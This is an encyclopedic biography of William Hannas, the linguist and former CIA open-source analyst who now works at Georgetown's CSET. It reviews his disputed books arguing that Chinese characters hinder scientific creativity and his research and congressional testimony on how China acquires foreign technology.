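# William Hannas: linguist, CIA open-source analyst and lead analyst at Georgetown's CSET

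## Education, government service and posts at Georgetown

William C. Hannas is an American linguist and former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who studies Chinese science and technology. He is Lead Analyst and a founding member of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. People who follow AI policy know him mostly through his CSET reports on China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. He usually writes these with Huey-Meei Chang, a CSET specialist in Chinese science and technology. He has testified on China to both houses of Congress, and reporters from The New York Times, Newsweek and WIRED have asked him for comment.

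Hannas wrote his AI reports late in his career. He first became known for two disputed books, published in 1997 and 2003, about the writing systems of China, Japan and Korea. He then became known for his work on how China acquires foreign technology, which he began tracking at the CIA.

### Submarines, ciphers and three degrees

CSET's two-paragraph biography of Hannas covers his whole career but gives dates only for his books. Most of the dates below therefore come from things he signed or said over the years, and some can only be narrowed to a range.

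Hannas started out on submarines and as a cryptanalyst, working to break foreign ciphers without the key. The submarines were presumably the US Navy's, since the author note for Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi's *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013) lists Navy service. He took a bachelor's degree in Chinese and Russian history at Temple University in Philadelphia, a master's in Chinese at the University of Chicago, and a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania. Between degrees he was both a student and a teacher at two Asian universities, Yonsei in Seoul and National Taiwan Normal in Taipei. He also served between degrees with the Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the US military's most secret special-operations units, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The Pentagon created that command in December 1980, so he finished at least one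 of the degrees, almost certainly the doctorate, after that.

Neither biography gives the title or year of Hannas's doctoral dissertation. The nearest dated evidence is a book review he signed from the University of Pennsylvania in February 1988, without indicating whether he was still a student there. In *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, his testimony to the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, Hannas (2025) recalled preparing a graduate thesis on what he called "China's cultural predisposition for holistic thought", but did not say which degree it was for. He told the senators that this habit of mind had served China well in practical matters but held back its basic science, and that his interest in Chinese technology transfer began with the thesis. He was recalling this decades later, in testimony arguing that China's reliance on foreign ideas has deep roots, whereas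 his publications at the time were about writing.

Victor Mair, the University of Pennsylvania professor of Chinese who taught Hannas in graduate school, edited much of that early writing. (Mair died on June 28, 2026, as Language Log announced in *Victor Mair RIP* (2026).) Mair edited *Sino-Platonic Papers*, an occasional series for work too unconventional or controversial to be published elsewhere. Its eighth issue, *Reviews (I)* (1988), opens with Hannas's review of *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* by J. Marshall Unger, then a Japanese-language scholar at the University of Hawaii. The review is one of Hannas's earliest signed pieces, and it indirectly concerns artificial intelligence. Unger's book is about the Fifth Generation project, Japan's government-backed attempt in the 1980s to build a new kind of computer for AI. He argued that Japan undertook the project because ordinary computers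 could not cope with Japanese script, which mixes Chinese characters (kanji) with phonetic signs (kana), and that the project would fail.

Hannas agreed with the main thesis. He concluded that alphabetic writing could do nearly everything kanji did, as well or better, and with less complexity. But he spent a good part of the review attacking the chapter on literacy. Unger had linked kanji to juvenile suicide and school violence, and Hannas pointed out that countries without a character script have the same problems. He also argued that a theory he no longer believed deserved a fairer hearing. According to this theory, characters help readers work out unfamiliar words because each one stands for a unit of meaning. In a reply in the same issue, written before he knew who the reviewer was, Unger called most of the complaints "groundless".

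### Teaching at Georgetown while working for the CIA

Hannas later became an assistant professor of Chinese at Georgetown, where he taught Chinese and Korean. He signed *Reflections on the “Unity” of Spoken and Written Chinese* (Hannas, 1994) from Georgetown's Department of Chinese and Japanese in December 1994, and had given a first version of the paper at a Georgetown linguistics conference that March. He was still at the university when he reviewed a book on East Asian literacy for *The Modern Language Journal* in 1997. The biographies give no start or end year for the post, so it can be dated only to the mid-1990s.

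Hannas opened the 1994 paper by asserting that Chinese is not a language. He argued that it is a group of seven or eight languages about as far apart as the Romance languages of Europe, and that the characters do not bridge them, because a Cantonese speaker who reads an academic article is reading it in Mandarin, as a second language. As part of his evidence, he reported speaking Wu, the variety of the Shanghai region, with friends so that Mandarin speakers nearby could not eavesdrop, and being shut out himself when bilingual acquaintances switched from Mandarin to Min, which people speak in Fujian and Taiwan. In a footnote he promised a book called *The Myth of Asian Writing*, which looks like a working title for the one he published in 1997.

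Hannas also researched Korean, a less common subject among scholars of Chinese. He contributed an essay on Korean views of writing reform to Mair's *Schriftfestschrift* (1991), a volume in honor of the Chinese-language scholar John DeFrancis. In *Korea's attempts to eliminate Chinese characters and the implications for Romanizing Chinese* (1995), he used Korea's experience to examine what China would need to do if it switched to an alphabet.

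Hannas speaks twelve languages, according to Eakin's (2003) New York Times article *Writing as a Block for Asians*. She quoted Mair's opinion that nobody else "on the globe" knew all the relevant languages as well. Mair was not a neutral judge, because he had taught Hannas and then edited the series in which the 2003 book came out. Still, Eakin found few people who doubted Hannas's qualifications as a linguist, though several scholars she interviewed rejected his conclusions.

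During his Georgetown years, according to CSET, Hannas also served with "the CIA's Open Source Enterprise", monitoring publications in Asian languages. The CIA had no office of that name in the 1990s, when the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) did this work. CSET's biography evidently uses the modern name for the older organization.

### Open-source intelligence and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service

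Open-source intelligence is drawn from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as journals, news and official notices. Volume and language are bigger obstacles than access. If a provincial Chinese ministry announces a research program on its website, the announcement is useless in Washington unless someone there is looking for it, can read it, and knows enough about the field to see why it matters. A person trained in Chinese and Korean who could follow technical writing was well suited to this work.

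FBIS was the main American organization for such work. It began in 1941 as a unit of the Federal Communications Commission that recorded and translated foreign radio broadcasts, especially wartime propaganda. The CIA took it over in 1947, and over the following decades FBIS also began to monitor newspapers, television and technical journals. In 2005 the director of national intelligence, an office Congress had recently created to coordinate the US intelligence agencies, turned FBIS into the Open Source Center, which the CIA continued to run. The CIA renamed the center the Open Source Enterprise in 2015 and placed it in a new directorate for digital work.

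Hannas rose to the Senior Intelligence Service, the CIA's executive grades, where his title was executive expert for advanced technical projects. He won the agency's McCone Award for technological innovation three times, though the biography doesn't include the years or the reasons for the awards. On October 19, 2023, he told a House subcommittee that at the CIA he had managed the use of open sources on Chinese science and technology and had built a program to track China's transfer of American technologies (House Judiciary Committee, *IP and Strategic Competition with China*, 2023).

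Published descriptions of Hannas's employer have changed over time. In 2003 Eakin introduced him as a senior officer at FBIS, "a federal agency in Washington", and did not mention the CIA. In 2013 the author note for the book by Hannas and colleagues placed him in a senior executive position in "a component of the US federal government". The note on one of his two co-authors, Anna Puglisi, uses the same phrase. CSET names the CIA as his employer, as Hannas did at the 2023 hearing, and The Washington Times (2023) called him a former CIA officer in its report the next day.

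These descriptions are consistent, since FBIS was part of the CIA. They most likely differ because Hannas was still a serving officer in 2003 and 2013 and had left by the time CSET wrote its version. The 2013 note is in the present tense, so he was in government when the book came out. He went from the CIA to CSET, which opened in January 2019. None of the published biographies has a date for his departure, but he must have left between the book's publication and CSET's opening, or very soon after the opening.

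Hannas later told the House Judiciary Committee that American intelligence agencies had failed to pursue science and technology intelligence seriously, meaning the work of identifying and following foreign research that could become a threat. He blamed them for "relegating open source intelligence to an enabler of classified collection". In that role, published material mostly helps to direct or supplement secret reporting, and analysts seldom treat it as worth pursuing in its own right. He called American monitoring of foreign science "frankly pathetic" and "worse than useless", arguing that token efforts let officials believe somebody is doing the job. He accepted some of the responsibility because he had been part of the system.

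His remedy was a new national science and technology analysis center, preferably outside the intelligence community. If that proved impossible, he wanted a stand-alone unit directly under the director of national intelligence. The center would collect and analyze unclassified material, make forecasts, support policymakers and help counter foreign threats.

Hannas was well placed to judge the effort he criticized, since he had run part of it. He is also an advocate for his own specialty, and outsiders can do little to check his claims because the CIA's open-source office releases little of its work. His charge that the agencies undervalue open sources is specific enough for Congress to investigate, but in his spoken statement he gave the subcommittee no measure of output or spending to support his verdict of "pathetic."

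### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Georgetown set up CSET within its School of Foreign Service to give policymakers unclassified analysis of how new technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds high-risk research for American intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, provided most of the money, starting with a grant of $55 million over five years. It had already been funding work on the risks of advanced AI for several years.

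The arrangement suited Hannas's background. CSET works from published material, and its staff includes data scientists, software engineers and a translation manager as well as policy analysts. It can do in public, with Chinese-language sources, much of what an open-source office does inside government, and anyone can read the results. Hannas told the Senate committee in 2025 that he tracks technology threats posed by China at CSET and had managed "the same portfolio" at the CIA.

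He signed that testimony, of July 23, 2025, as Research Professor and Lead Analyst, so he again holds a professorial title at Georgetown, where he taught Chinese and Korean in the 1990s. In late July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page listed him only as Lead Analyst, working on Chinese technology transfer and on China's priorities and concerns in science and technology. The same page listed Chang as Senior China S&T Specialist and Helen Toner as the center's executive director.

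## The books on East Asian writing systems

Hannas argued against Chinese characters in both of his early books. In *Asia's Orthographic Dilemma* (1997), he argued that characters are a bad way to write the languages of East Asia. In *The Writing on the Wall* (2003), he argued that they also hold back scientific creativity, a much bigger claim that drew far more criticism. Unger, who had attacked Japanese script in a book of his own, seems to have accepted the practical complaint but rejected the claim about creativity.

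### How a character differs from a letter

In *Chinese Writing*, a chapter of the 2003 book, Hannas uses the word for hunter to compare English and Mandarin. English *hunter* has two morphemes, the smallest units of language that carry meaning. *Hunt* can stand alone as a word, but *-er* can't. Mandarin *lièrén* (猎人) also has two morphemes, *liè* meaning "hunt" and *rén* meaning "person", but here *liè* is the one that can't stand alone. Each morpheme is one syllable long and is written with one character, so 猎 represents both the sound *liè* and the meaning "hunt". This is why linguists call the script morphosyllabic.

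A letter stands for much less than a Chinese character does. The *h* in *hunter* is only part of a syllable and has no meaning of its own, and a reader has to join it to its neighbors to get anything pronounceable. A reader of Chinese gets the whole syllable *liè* ("hunt") from 猎, because no stroke in the character corresponds to the *l* or to the vowel. Hannas estimates that 85 to 90 percent of characters combine a part that hints at the sound with a part, called a radical, that hints at the meaning. The sound hint is always to a whole syllable, never to a single consonant or vowel. For example, 其 (*qí*) by itself means "his, hers or its", but with the wood radical it means "chess", and with the moon radical, "period of time".

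### The practical case: *Asia's Orthographic Dilemma*

The 1997 book opens with a chapter each on Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, describing how people came to write each language and how they tried to reform the script. Hannas then argues, one chapter at a time, against the usual claims that characters represent ideas directly, are easy to learn, can be read faster and suit these languages. The last part covers reform and computers. He dismisses partial reforms, under headings that include "The Chimera of Reform" and "The futility of character 'simplification'". DeFrancis wrote the foreword.

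Hannas's most original argument is that Chinese characters created the homonym problem their defenders say they solve. Mandarin has many morphemes that sound alike, and characters distinguish them on the page. But because characters look so different from one another, anyone who coins a term in writing can ignore how it sounds. Hannas argues that over the centuries educated writers therefore built up a large vocabulary out of short syllables that readers could tell apart but listeners often couldn't. As he put it in *Chinese Writing*, "The only utility characters offer is relief from the distortions their own use created."

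He explains the one-syllable morpheme in a similar way. Earlier stages of Chinese had many morphemes of two or more syllables, and Shanghainese and Min, which have no written standard, still do. Hannas blames two habits of literate people for Mandarin's shift to one-syllable morphemes. They felt obliged to find a meaning for every character, even when two characters together spelled out a single morpheme. They also dropped one of the two characters when the other was distinctive enough to identify the whole term. He says Chinese writers still do this when they borrow a long foreign word and then cut it down to one syllable.

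The comparison with Shanghainese and Min is good evidence because it holds the language family roughly constant and varies the writing. But it supports the point about syllables better than the point about homonyms. Historical linguists attribute much of the homophony to Mandarin's loss of many consonants that once kept syllables apart, a change that would have happened in speech whatever writing system people used. Hannas's account may still be right for the learned vocabulary, which writers did create on paper. It also lets him answer the worry that Chinese in an alphabet would be full of ambiguities, since he expects writers to choose clearer words once they can no longer rely on characters.

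Characters are also hard to memorize. The largest dictionaries have more than 50,000 entries, but many of these are variants or no longer used. Using modern sources, Hannas put the number in use at about 6,900, of which 4,500 are enough for most kinds of reading. An average character has ten to twelve strokes. Learning characters by their parts is of limited help because there are about 850 parts that hint at sound and some 200 radicals, and the learner must also remember where each part goes.

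One linguist who reviewed *Asia's Orthographic Dilemma* was a sympathetic reader, already convinced by earlier critics of characters. The reviewer wondered whether the world needed another diatribe against characters and decided that it unfortunately did, because myths about them persisted even among linguists. The reviewer placed Hannas in the tradition of DeFrancis and Unger and thought he went beyond them "for better and for worse". No earlier critical work had covered all four languages.

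The practical complaint doesn't depend on Hannas's later claims about creativity. David Moser (2016) made much the same complaint in *Backward Thinking about Orientalism and Chinese Characters* without mentioning creativity. Chinese children spend a huge amount of time memorizing characters, and they also learn pinyin, the official romanization, for the pronunciations. Adults who type in pinyin forget how to write characters by hand, to the point that Chinese state media put on televised writing contests to revive the skill.

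### The creativity argument: *The Writing on the Wall*

Going by the publisher's chapter list, Hannas spends roughly the first 80 pages of the 2003 book on how Japan, China and South Korea borrow technology from the West, and doesn't reach the alphabet until page 139. He argues that learning an alphabet trains people to analyze and to think abstractly, and that scientific breakthroughs depend on both skills. In his view, scripts whose signs stand for whole syllables don't provide this training, so East Asia makes fewer breakthroughs and borrows more.

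Hannas summarized his view of the alphabet's effect in e-mails to the journalist Didi Kirsten Tatlow, who later edited a book on technology transfer with him. As Tatlow (2012) reported in *Language and China's 'Practical Creativity'*, he thinks alphabetic readers must break syllables into segments of sound and cluster those segments into larger, more flexible units, as a child does when sounding out *hunter*. In *The Anatomy of Creativity*, the 2003 book's chapter on how people arrive at new ideas, he adds that the brain adapts to whatever tasks it performs, and that a task's purpose is irrelevant so long as the processes are "congruent". This is the weakest part of the argument, because it requires practice at spelling to carry over into physics and chemistry, and psychologists who have looked for transfer between such different skills have usually found little of it.

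Hannas offers much more evidence that breakthroughs need analysis. Most innovation, he says, rearranges parts that everyone in a field already recognizes as parts. A breakthrough happens when someone notices that a pattern from a distant field fits the problem. To notice this, the person must first break the problem down, because the familiar units hide the resemblance. He cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose group wrote analogy-making programs that, when stuck, broke up structures they had already built. He also cites a study of scientific laboratories by a researcher named Dunbar. In the one laboratory where the staff didn't reason by analogy, they all had similar backgrounds and made no progress on their research task.

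Hannas links these processes to the brain's two hemispheres, with analysis on the left and loose association on the right. He cites a 1977 study in which patients who had lost part of the left hemisphere couldn't settle on an answer even after finding a suitable one, while those with damage on the right stuck to a hypothesis after it had failed. He infers that creative people need both kinds of thinking and a good connection between them, and he thinks alphabetic reading exercises that connection too. He had considered leaving the hemispheres out because popular psychology had given the subject a bad name.

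These studies are about how people think in general. None of them compared people who read alphabets with people who read characters, so they can show that analysis matters to creativity but not that people learn analysis by spelling.

Hannas told Tatlow that characters map to syllables, which are "natural concrete units", so the reader does no analysis and little abstraction. He says the same of syllabic scripts such as Japanese kana. He also says that years of rote copying make people conformist and focus them on means instead of ends.

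Korea and Vietnam are awkward for this part of the theory. Hangul, the Korean script, has letters for single consonants and vowels, so learning it seems to provide exactly the training Hannas has in mind. He puts the word "alphabet" in quotation marks for Korean, probably because Koreans group the letters into square blocks, one to a syllable. Vietnam gave up characters for a Roman alphabet about a century ago, and Hannas calls that reform "unfinished". Still, if the theory is right and other things are equal, Vietnamese scientists should have gained some advantage over Japanese ones. Vietnam spent much of the century poor or at war, which complicates the comparison. But East Asia and the West also differ in more than their writing systems, and Hannas rests his case on comparing them.

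Eakin lists the data Hannas used to support his claim that East Asia borrows more than it discovers: research practices, technology piracy, graduate study abroad, and the thousands of Western technical terms in East Asian languages. Eakin also quotes Susumu Tonegawa, a Japanese Nobel laureate in medicine, who complained that Japan makes money from science that the West creates at great expense.

His most interesting evidence is that Asian scientists who work in the West, in Western languages, are as creative as anyone there. Hannas takes this to show that the problem lies in the script and not in the people. But nearly all of those scientists learned to read in an Asian script as children, so if early reading shapes the mind as he describes, they should still have the handicap. In his e-mails to Tatlow, he answers that the effects are reversible and that such people may flourish in a culture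 that supports deep creativity, such as a Western laboratory. That makes the theory consistent with the emigrants' success, but the laboratory's money, colleagues and tolerance for argument could then explain the whole difference.

In *The Anatomy of Creativity*, Hannas accepts that conformist schooling, lack of privacy, social uniformity and centralized government also discourage new ideas, but concludes that orthography "perhaps stands out as the most important" factor. He notes that the correlation between IQ and creativity fades above an IQ of about 120. If creativity did follow intellect, he says, his thesis would have no basis, since nobody could doubt the intellectual abilities of East Asians.

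### Critics and supporters

Most of the published objections come from the scholars Eakin interviewed for The New York Times in May 2003. Steven Pinker, then a cognitive psychologist at MIT, thought the book's method was very likely flawed. He said that connecting a type of script with a trait such as creativity would require studying all the cultures that use syllabaries. Hannas had looked at a handful of neighboring countries with a long shared history, so he could not easily separate the effect of their writing from the other things they share.

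Unger, by then at Ohio State University, asked how anyone could know that writing was responsible and not some other part of the culture, and why a script should affect how people think more than "whether they use telephones." One rival explanation came from the psychologist Richard Nisbett, whose *The Geography of Thought* had just come out. He attributed the weak record of Japanese science to a respect for elders that sends money to mediocre older scientists, and to a tendency to avoid debate. Hannas comes closest to an answer when he concedes that orthography is only "perhaps" the main factor, but he gives no way to measure one cause against another.

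Nathan Sivin, a historian of Chinese science at the University of Pennsylvania, denied that there was much of a deficit to explain. He called the claim "nonsense" and said that one Japanese Nobel Prize in ten years was fantastic compared with Portugal or Norway. He undercounted, since four Japanese scientists won Nobels between 2000 and 2002. But the comparison favors Japan because it is far larger than either country, and Nobel Prizes mostly reward work done decades earlier.

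Jerome Packard, a professor of Chinese linguistics at the University of Illinois, objected to the tone but didn't argue against the thesis. "Bill may be right," he said, but he would rather not make such statements because they sound demeaning. Hannas told Eakin he worried that people would take him to mean that Asians lack intellect, and said that "nothing could be further from the truth."

Other linguists accused Hannas of reviving the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that a person's language determines how that person thinks. In the best-known attempt to apply it to Chinese, Alfred Bloom argued in 1981 that Chinese grammar makes it hard to reason about things that didn't happen, but other psychologists found serious flaws in his tests. Hannas was writing about scripts, not grammar, so Bloom's failure doesn't refute him. But Bloom had at least compared test results from Chinese and American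 students, which is the kind of evidence Hannas most needed.

The library journal *Choice* called the 2003 book well documented and said Hannas argued convincingly that a "creativity gap" exists. The publisher uses that line to promote the book, but the praise is for his claim that the gap exists, not for his explanation of it.

His most committed supporter was Mair, his former teacher and series editor. In an essay in *Reviews XI* on the spread of English in China, Mair (2004) called Hannas "courageous, prescient" and both books "landmark volumes", and referred readers to them for the deeper reasons behind China's enthusiasm for English. Mair also predicted that the character system would collapse "within several decades at most", because characters were multiplying so fast and drifting so far from speech, and he thought computers would struggle to accommodate it. But Moser, who shares Mair's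 low opinion of characters as a tool, wrote in 2016 that information technology had saved them from almost certain obsolescence.

Moser was answering the historian Thomas Mullaney, who had described modern complaints about Chinese script as a new form of Orientalism. Mullaney traced them to Hegel, who wrote that Chinese writing was "a great hindrance to the development of the sciences". Moser replied that the fiercest critics of characters had been Chinese, including the writer Lu Xun and Mao Zedong. Mao told the journalist Edgar Snow in 1936 that China would sooner or later have to abandon characters. This argument defends Hannas's 1997 book well but his 2003 book less well, because Lu Xun and Mao were worried about literacy and national survival, while Hannas's conclusion about science is close to Hegel's, though he reached it through cognitive psychology.

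Researchers have continued to study the question. Hye Pae's *Script Effects as the Hidden Drive of the Mind, Cognition, and Culture* (2020) is a book that examines whether European and East Asian scripts lead to different habits of thought, and a journal review of it lists both of Hannas's books in its references.

### What Hannas later said about Chinese creativity

By 2012 Hannas no longer considered the supposed gap much of a handicap. "You don't need to be creative to succeed," he wrote to Tatlow. He thought success goes to the early adapter and that China excelled at adapting, partly because the Chinese are good at improving existing models and partly because China had an enormous system for acquiring foreign technology. He believed China had built that system partly because of its cultural constraints, so his theory about writing became background to his theory about technology transfer.

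In October 2023 Hannas told the House Judiciary Committee it was a myth that China "can't create in AI or other high-tech disciplines", and said his team had come to greatly admire China's home-grown AI work. But in his 2025 Senate testimony he still blamed holistic thought for holding back China's basic science, and said the country's reliance on foreign ideas has historical roots "not easily overcome". He didn't mention writing systems in his Senate testimony or in his spoken statement to the House.

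The statements of 2023 and 2025 don't strictly contradict each other. Hannas has always said that the Chinese are inventive in a practical way, and much of AI is engineering. In the same Senate testimony he acknowledged that China's own accomplishments are growing. But he has moderated his view somewhat since 2003, when, in Eakin's summary, he blamed writing for East Asia's failure to make breakthroughs in technology as well as science. That view is hard to reconcile with his calling it a myth, in 2023, that China can't create in high-tech fields.

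His statements to the Senate and the House are hardest to reconcile on China's pursuit of AGI, the subject he cares about most. He told the House that the most important reason not to be complacent about Chinese AI was that China is pursuing alternative paths to AGI, in the hope of getting there first. Finding a new path is what he used to call deep creativity, which Chinese characters were supposed to discourage. If AGI requires that kind of creativity, the cultural obstacle he described to the Senate should make China less likely to reach it first. But the obstacle hardly matters to the race he warned Congress about if practical ingenuity is enough.

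## Tracking how China acquires foreign technology

Hannas's work on technology transfer grew out of the tracking program he built at the CIA. He told the House Judiciary Committee in 2023 that this work had led to two books, *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013) and *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2021), which he said became "de facto handbooks".

His method depends on China publishing a lot about its own efforts. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) describes how to trace an order from the top down. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues a directive to concentrate on some class of technologies. Ministries then write policies to carry it out, and outreach offices advertise for experts. Conferences on the subject follow, and it also appears in the posted minutes of Chinese professional associations abroad. Most of these documents cite the original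 directive, so a reader of Chinese can connect them. Open sources seldom reveal which office asked for a particular piece of technology.

Hannas told the House that American analysts could anticipate technology transfers by working out what China needs and can't develop on its own, then watching the channels it uses to fill those needs. He said Chinese scientists and administrators know that foreigners read what they write, but "they don't feel it in their gut". He mentioned pilot programs that had captured such material but didn't describe their results.

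### *Chinese Industrial Espionage*

Both of Hannas's co-authors on the 2013 book trained as Chinese linguists. James Mulvenon was already a leading specialist on Chinese cyber operations and on relations between China's army and the Communist Party. He has since worked for private firms, most recently Pamir Consulting (Kennedy, 2026). Anna Puglisi had studied in Beijing and then researched Chinese science policy as a visiting scholar at Nankai University. She later became National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia and then a senior fellow at CSET, according to her testimony to a Senate committee (Puglisi, 2023).

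The three worked mainly from Chinese-language sources, both official and unofficial. The most striking is a 1991 manual on collecting defense technology intelligence from open sources, which two Chinese officials compiled for a graduate course. A Beijing publisher sold it to the public, and the US government finished an English translation in 2000. The two officials tell collectors to choose targets carefully, to judge their work by feedback from the people who use it, and to watch for documents that American agencies have declassified by mistake. They also argue that a patient reader can often piece together the outline of a secret from public material.

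Hannas and colleagues concluded that China runs a deliberate, state-sponsored program to avoid the cost of research by using other countries' ideas, and that "there is nothing like it in the world". Most of the program is public. Foreign companies open laboratories in China because it suits them. National transfer centers connect businesses with universities and research institutes. Groups in the United States, with help from Chinese diplomats, look for new technology and find Chinese customers for it. One in Washington, DC also works out how to move the technology cheaply and helps start the resulting projects. Other organizations keep databases of Chinese scholars abroad to match their skills to what particular industries lack.

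The book also gives a figure of about 440,000 foreign experts working in China each year, half of them from the West and Japan. The figure is a poor measure of technology transfer, because the Chinese agency that handles foreign experts also counts language teachers.

Hannas and his co-authors rejected several popular beliefs about ordinary Chinese spying. The "thousand grains of sand" theory holds that China relies on huge numbers of amateurs who each bring home a little information. Another belief is that Chinese intelligence prefers to recruit ethnic Chinese. Hannas and his co-authors argued that Chinese case officers use much the same methods as those of other countries, including payment, and that they want many more agents who aren't ethnic Chinese but have failed to recruit them.

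Arturo Munoz reviewed the book for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in December 2015. He called it the most thorough and insightful account so far of how China acquires foreign technology. But he thought the authors were so eager to debunk myths that they played down a real difference, which is that China supplements standard spying with less usual techniques, such as drawing information out of visiting scientists at meetings held to "exchange ideas". He also found the title misleading, since a large part of the book isn't about espionage. The CIA employed Hannas, so Munoz's praise counts for less than his reservations. *The China Quarterly*, a leading academic journal on modern China, reviewed the book in 2014.

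Munoz's complaint about the title is fair, and it matters for policy because prosecutors and counterintelligence officers can act against espionage but can do little about a company that chooses to open a laboratory in Beijing.

### Legal, illegal and extralegal transfers

Hannas edited the 2021 book, subtitled *Beyond Espionage*, with Didi Kirsten Tatlow, the journalist who had written about his creativity theory in 2012. The 2013 book had concentrated on the United States, but a third of the new one deals with China's networks elsewhere. Tatlow and two co-authors wrote a chapter on Europe, and another chapter covers Germany. Hannas and Chang wrote the introduction, Mulvenon and Chenny Zhang covered defense technology, and Puglisi attacked what she called "the myth of the stateless global society". Other contributors wrote about commerce, China's talent programs and people who serve China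 while working abroad.

By then Hannas was sorting transfers into three types, which he and Chang had set out in their 2019 report.

Legal transfers include buying a company, licensing its technology, enrolling students at American universities and reading patents. Hannas and his co-authors (2013) gave the example of Microsoft's research center in China, which produces many patents and breaks no law. Hannas (2025) told the Senate small-business committee that such transfers are easy to spot but hard to counter, because Americans often confuse "legal" with "in the U.S. interest".

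Illegal transfers include hacking, theft by insiders and breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Hannas mentioned composite materials for jet engines among his examples for the Senate. He may have been thinking of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom an American jury convicted in 2021 of plotting to steal trade secrets from GE Aviation and other companies. The GE scheme began in 2017, when one of the company's engineers was invited to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing.

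A paid visit of that kind is typical of what Hannas and Chang call extralegal transfers, which usually escape outside scrutiny, so nobody can tell whether they are legal. They list a dozen kinds of organization involved. One is the front organization, such as the China Association for International Exchange of Personnel, which presents itself as non-governmental but shares offices and staff with the state agency for foreign experts. Another is the talent program, which pays scientists abroad for their help. Some programs have a "two bases" arrangement, under which the scientist keeps a job overseas and sends information to China. The best-known program is the Thousand Talents Plan, which China started in 2008 to recruit 1,000 people over five to ten years. According to the Hoover Institution, the plan's own websites list more than 300 US government researchers and more than 600 employees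 of American companies who took its money, many without telling their employers.

The extralegal category is Hannas's most useful idea about technology transfer, because it covers activity that neither trade officials nor prosecutors normally see. Its definition is also hard to keep consistent. At the House hearing, Hannas first described it as "anything that we don't want to happen that's being transferred". The chairman, Darrell Issa, asked whether he meant theft. "Yes, I guess so," Hannas answered. Moments later he returned to the proper definition, that nobody knows whether the transfer is legal because nobody is watching. "We can, but we don't," he added. In 2019, however, he and Chang had called the legality of these transfers "unknowable". If his statement at the hearing is right, the category would shrink if Americans monitored more.

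The illegal list includes reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. But in 2016 Congress wrote into federal trade-secret law that this is not an improper way to learn a secret, although a copy may still infringe a patent.

Hannas has also become more certain that Beijing directs the whole effort. In 2019 he and Chang wrote that parts of the network were highly systematic but much of it was "disorganized and duplicative", and mostly the product of ad hoc initiatives. They left open how far anyone coordinates it. In 2025 he told the Senate that it was "pure myth" to think opportunistic individuals were responsible, and described a "soup-to-nuts system" that the central government had directed since the 1950s. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can pay for a system without managing every part. But the 2019 account is closer to what open sources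 can establish, because they usually don't identify an office that ordered a specific technology.

In written testimony to the House, Hannas traced China's habit of borrowing foreign technology to a nineteenth-century policy of keeping Chinese learning as the substance and using Western learning for practical purposes. He said that Japan and South Korea had stopped borrowing once they became technologically proficient, but that China would not. This is hard to reconcile with his 2003 book, which attributed all three countries' borrowing to their writing systems, since Japan still writes with characters.

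### The 100,000 technology watchers

In January 2021 Hannas and Chang published *China's STI Operations*, a CSET report on the part of the system that collects published foreign research. STI stands for science and technology intelligence, which in China is a profession with its own degrees, manuals and more than a dozen journals. Its statutes date from 1958, and it helped China develop nuclear weapons. Hannas and Chang wrote that Chinese officials, unlike their American counterparts, treat open sources as the intelligence of first resort, and that the country's top leaders rely on them for national decisions.

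In the Bloomberg article *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*, Hannas called this reading "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort to gather the world's technology.

The most quoted number in *China's STI Operations* is its estimate of some 100,000 science and technology intelligence workers. Hannas told the House that the figure was "more than 100,000 professionals", "by their admission", and that it came "right out of the horse's mouth", but he named no Chinese document in his spoken testimony. When he gave the Senate the same figure in 2025, his footnote cited the report, whose summary gives no Chinese source for it either. The Wall Street Journal, in *Rise of Open-Source Intelligence Tests U.S. Spies* (2022), credited the estimate to Hannas's research. The estimate can therefore be publicly traced only to Hannas and Chang, and the Chinese admission behind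 it remains unidentified.

*Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, an undated CSET memo by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, gives a much lower figure of "more than 60,000" open-source collectors and analysts. The 2021 total also includes "field operatives", which might explain the difference, or the two numbers may come from different years.

Their work matters more than their exact number. The Chinese word for their field, *qingbao*, means both "information" and "intelligence", as Hannas and Chang point out. A Chinese journal article on the profession's future uses "information" in its English title, *Opinions on the Development of China's Scientific and Technological Information in the New Era*, where Hannas would write "intelligence". Someone who indexes foreign journals for a provincial library could count as a *qingbao* worker, but few Americans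 would picture that person on hearing "S&T intelligence operatives", the phrase Hannas used in the Senate.

This weakens the comparison he drew when he told the House that at times he could count on one hand the people in the US intelligence community looking seriously at Chinese science. A fair American total would include technical librarians, patent searchers and corporate analysts. China would probably still be far ahead, since few Americans in those jobs read Chinese, but the ratio would be much smaller than 100,000 to five.

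### A center outside the intelligence agencies

To correct this imbalance, Hannas proposed a national science and technology analysis center to the House in October 2023. When members questioned him, he estimated that 95 to 98 percent of what anyone needs to know about foreign science is available from open sources. He said he had seen intelligence reports that drew almost entirely on such sources, to which the agencies had added a classified snippet "to justify their budgets and whatnot". He also thought the agencies were too focused on current events to follow research that might take decades to matter.

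The CSET memo has the fuller design. Chhabra and colleagues wanted an independent body, like the National Science Foundation, that could help decide where to invest in research, detect unwanted transfers and advise universities, companies and state governments. They wanted it outside the intelligence community partly because the laws that govern intelligence agencies make it hard for them to share information with outsiders, who own most of the technology at risk.

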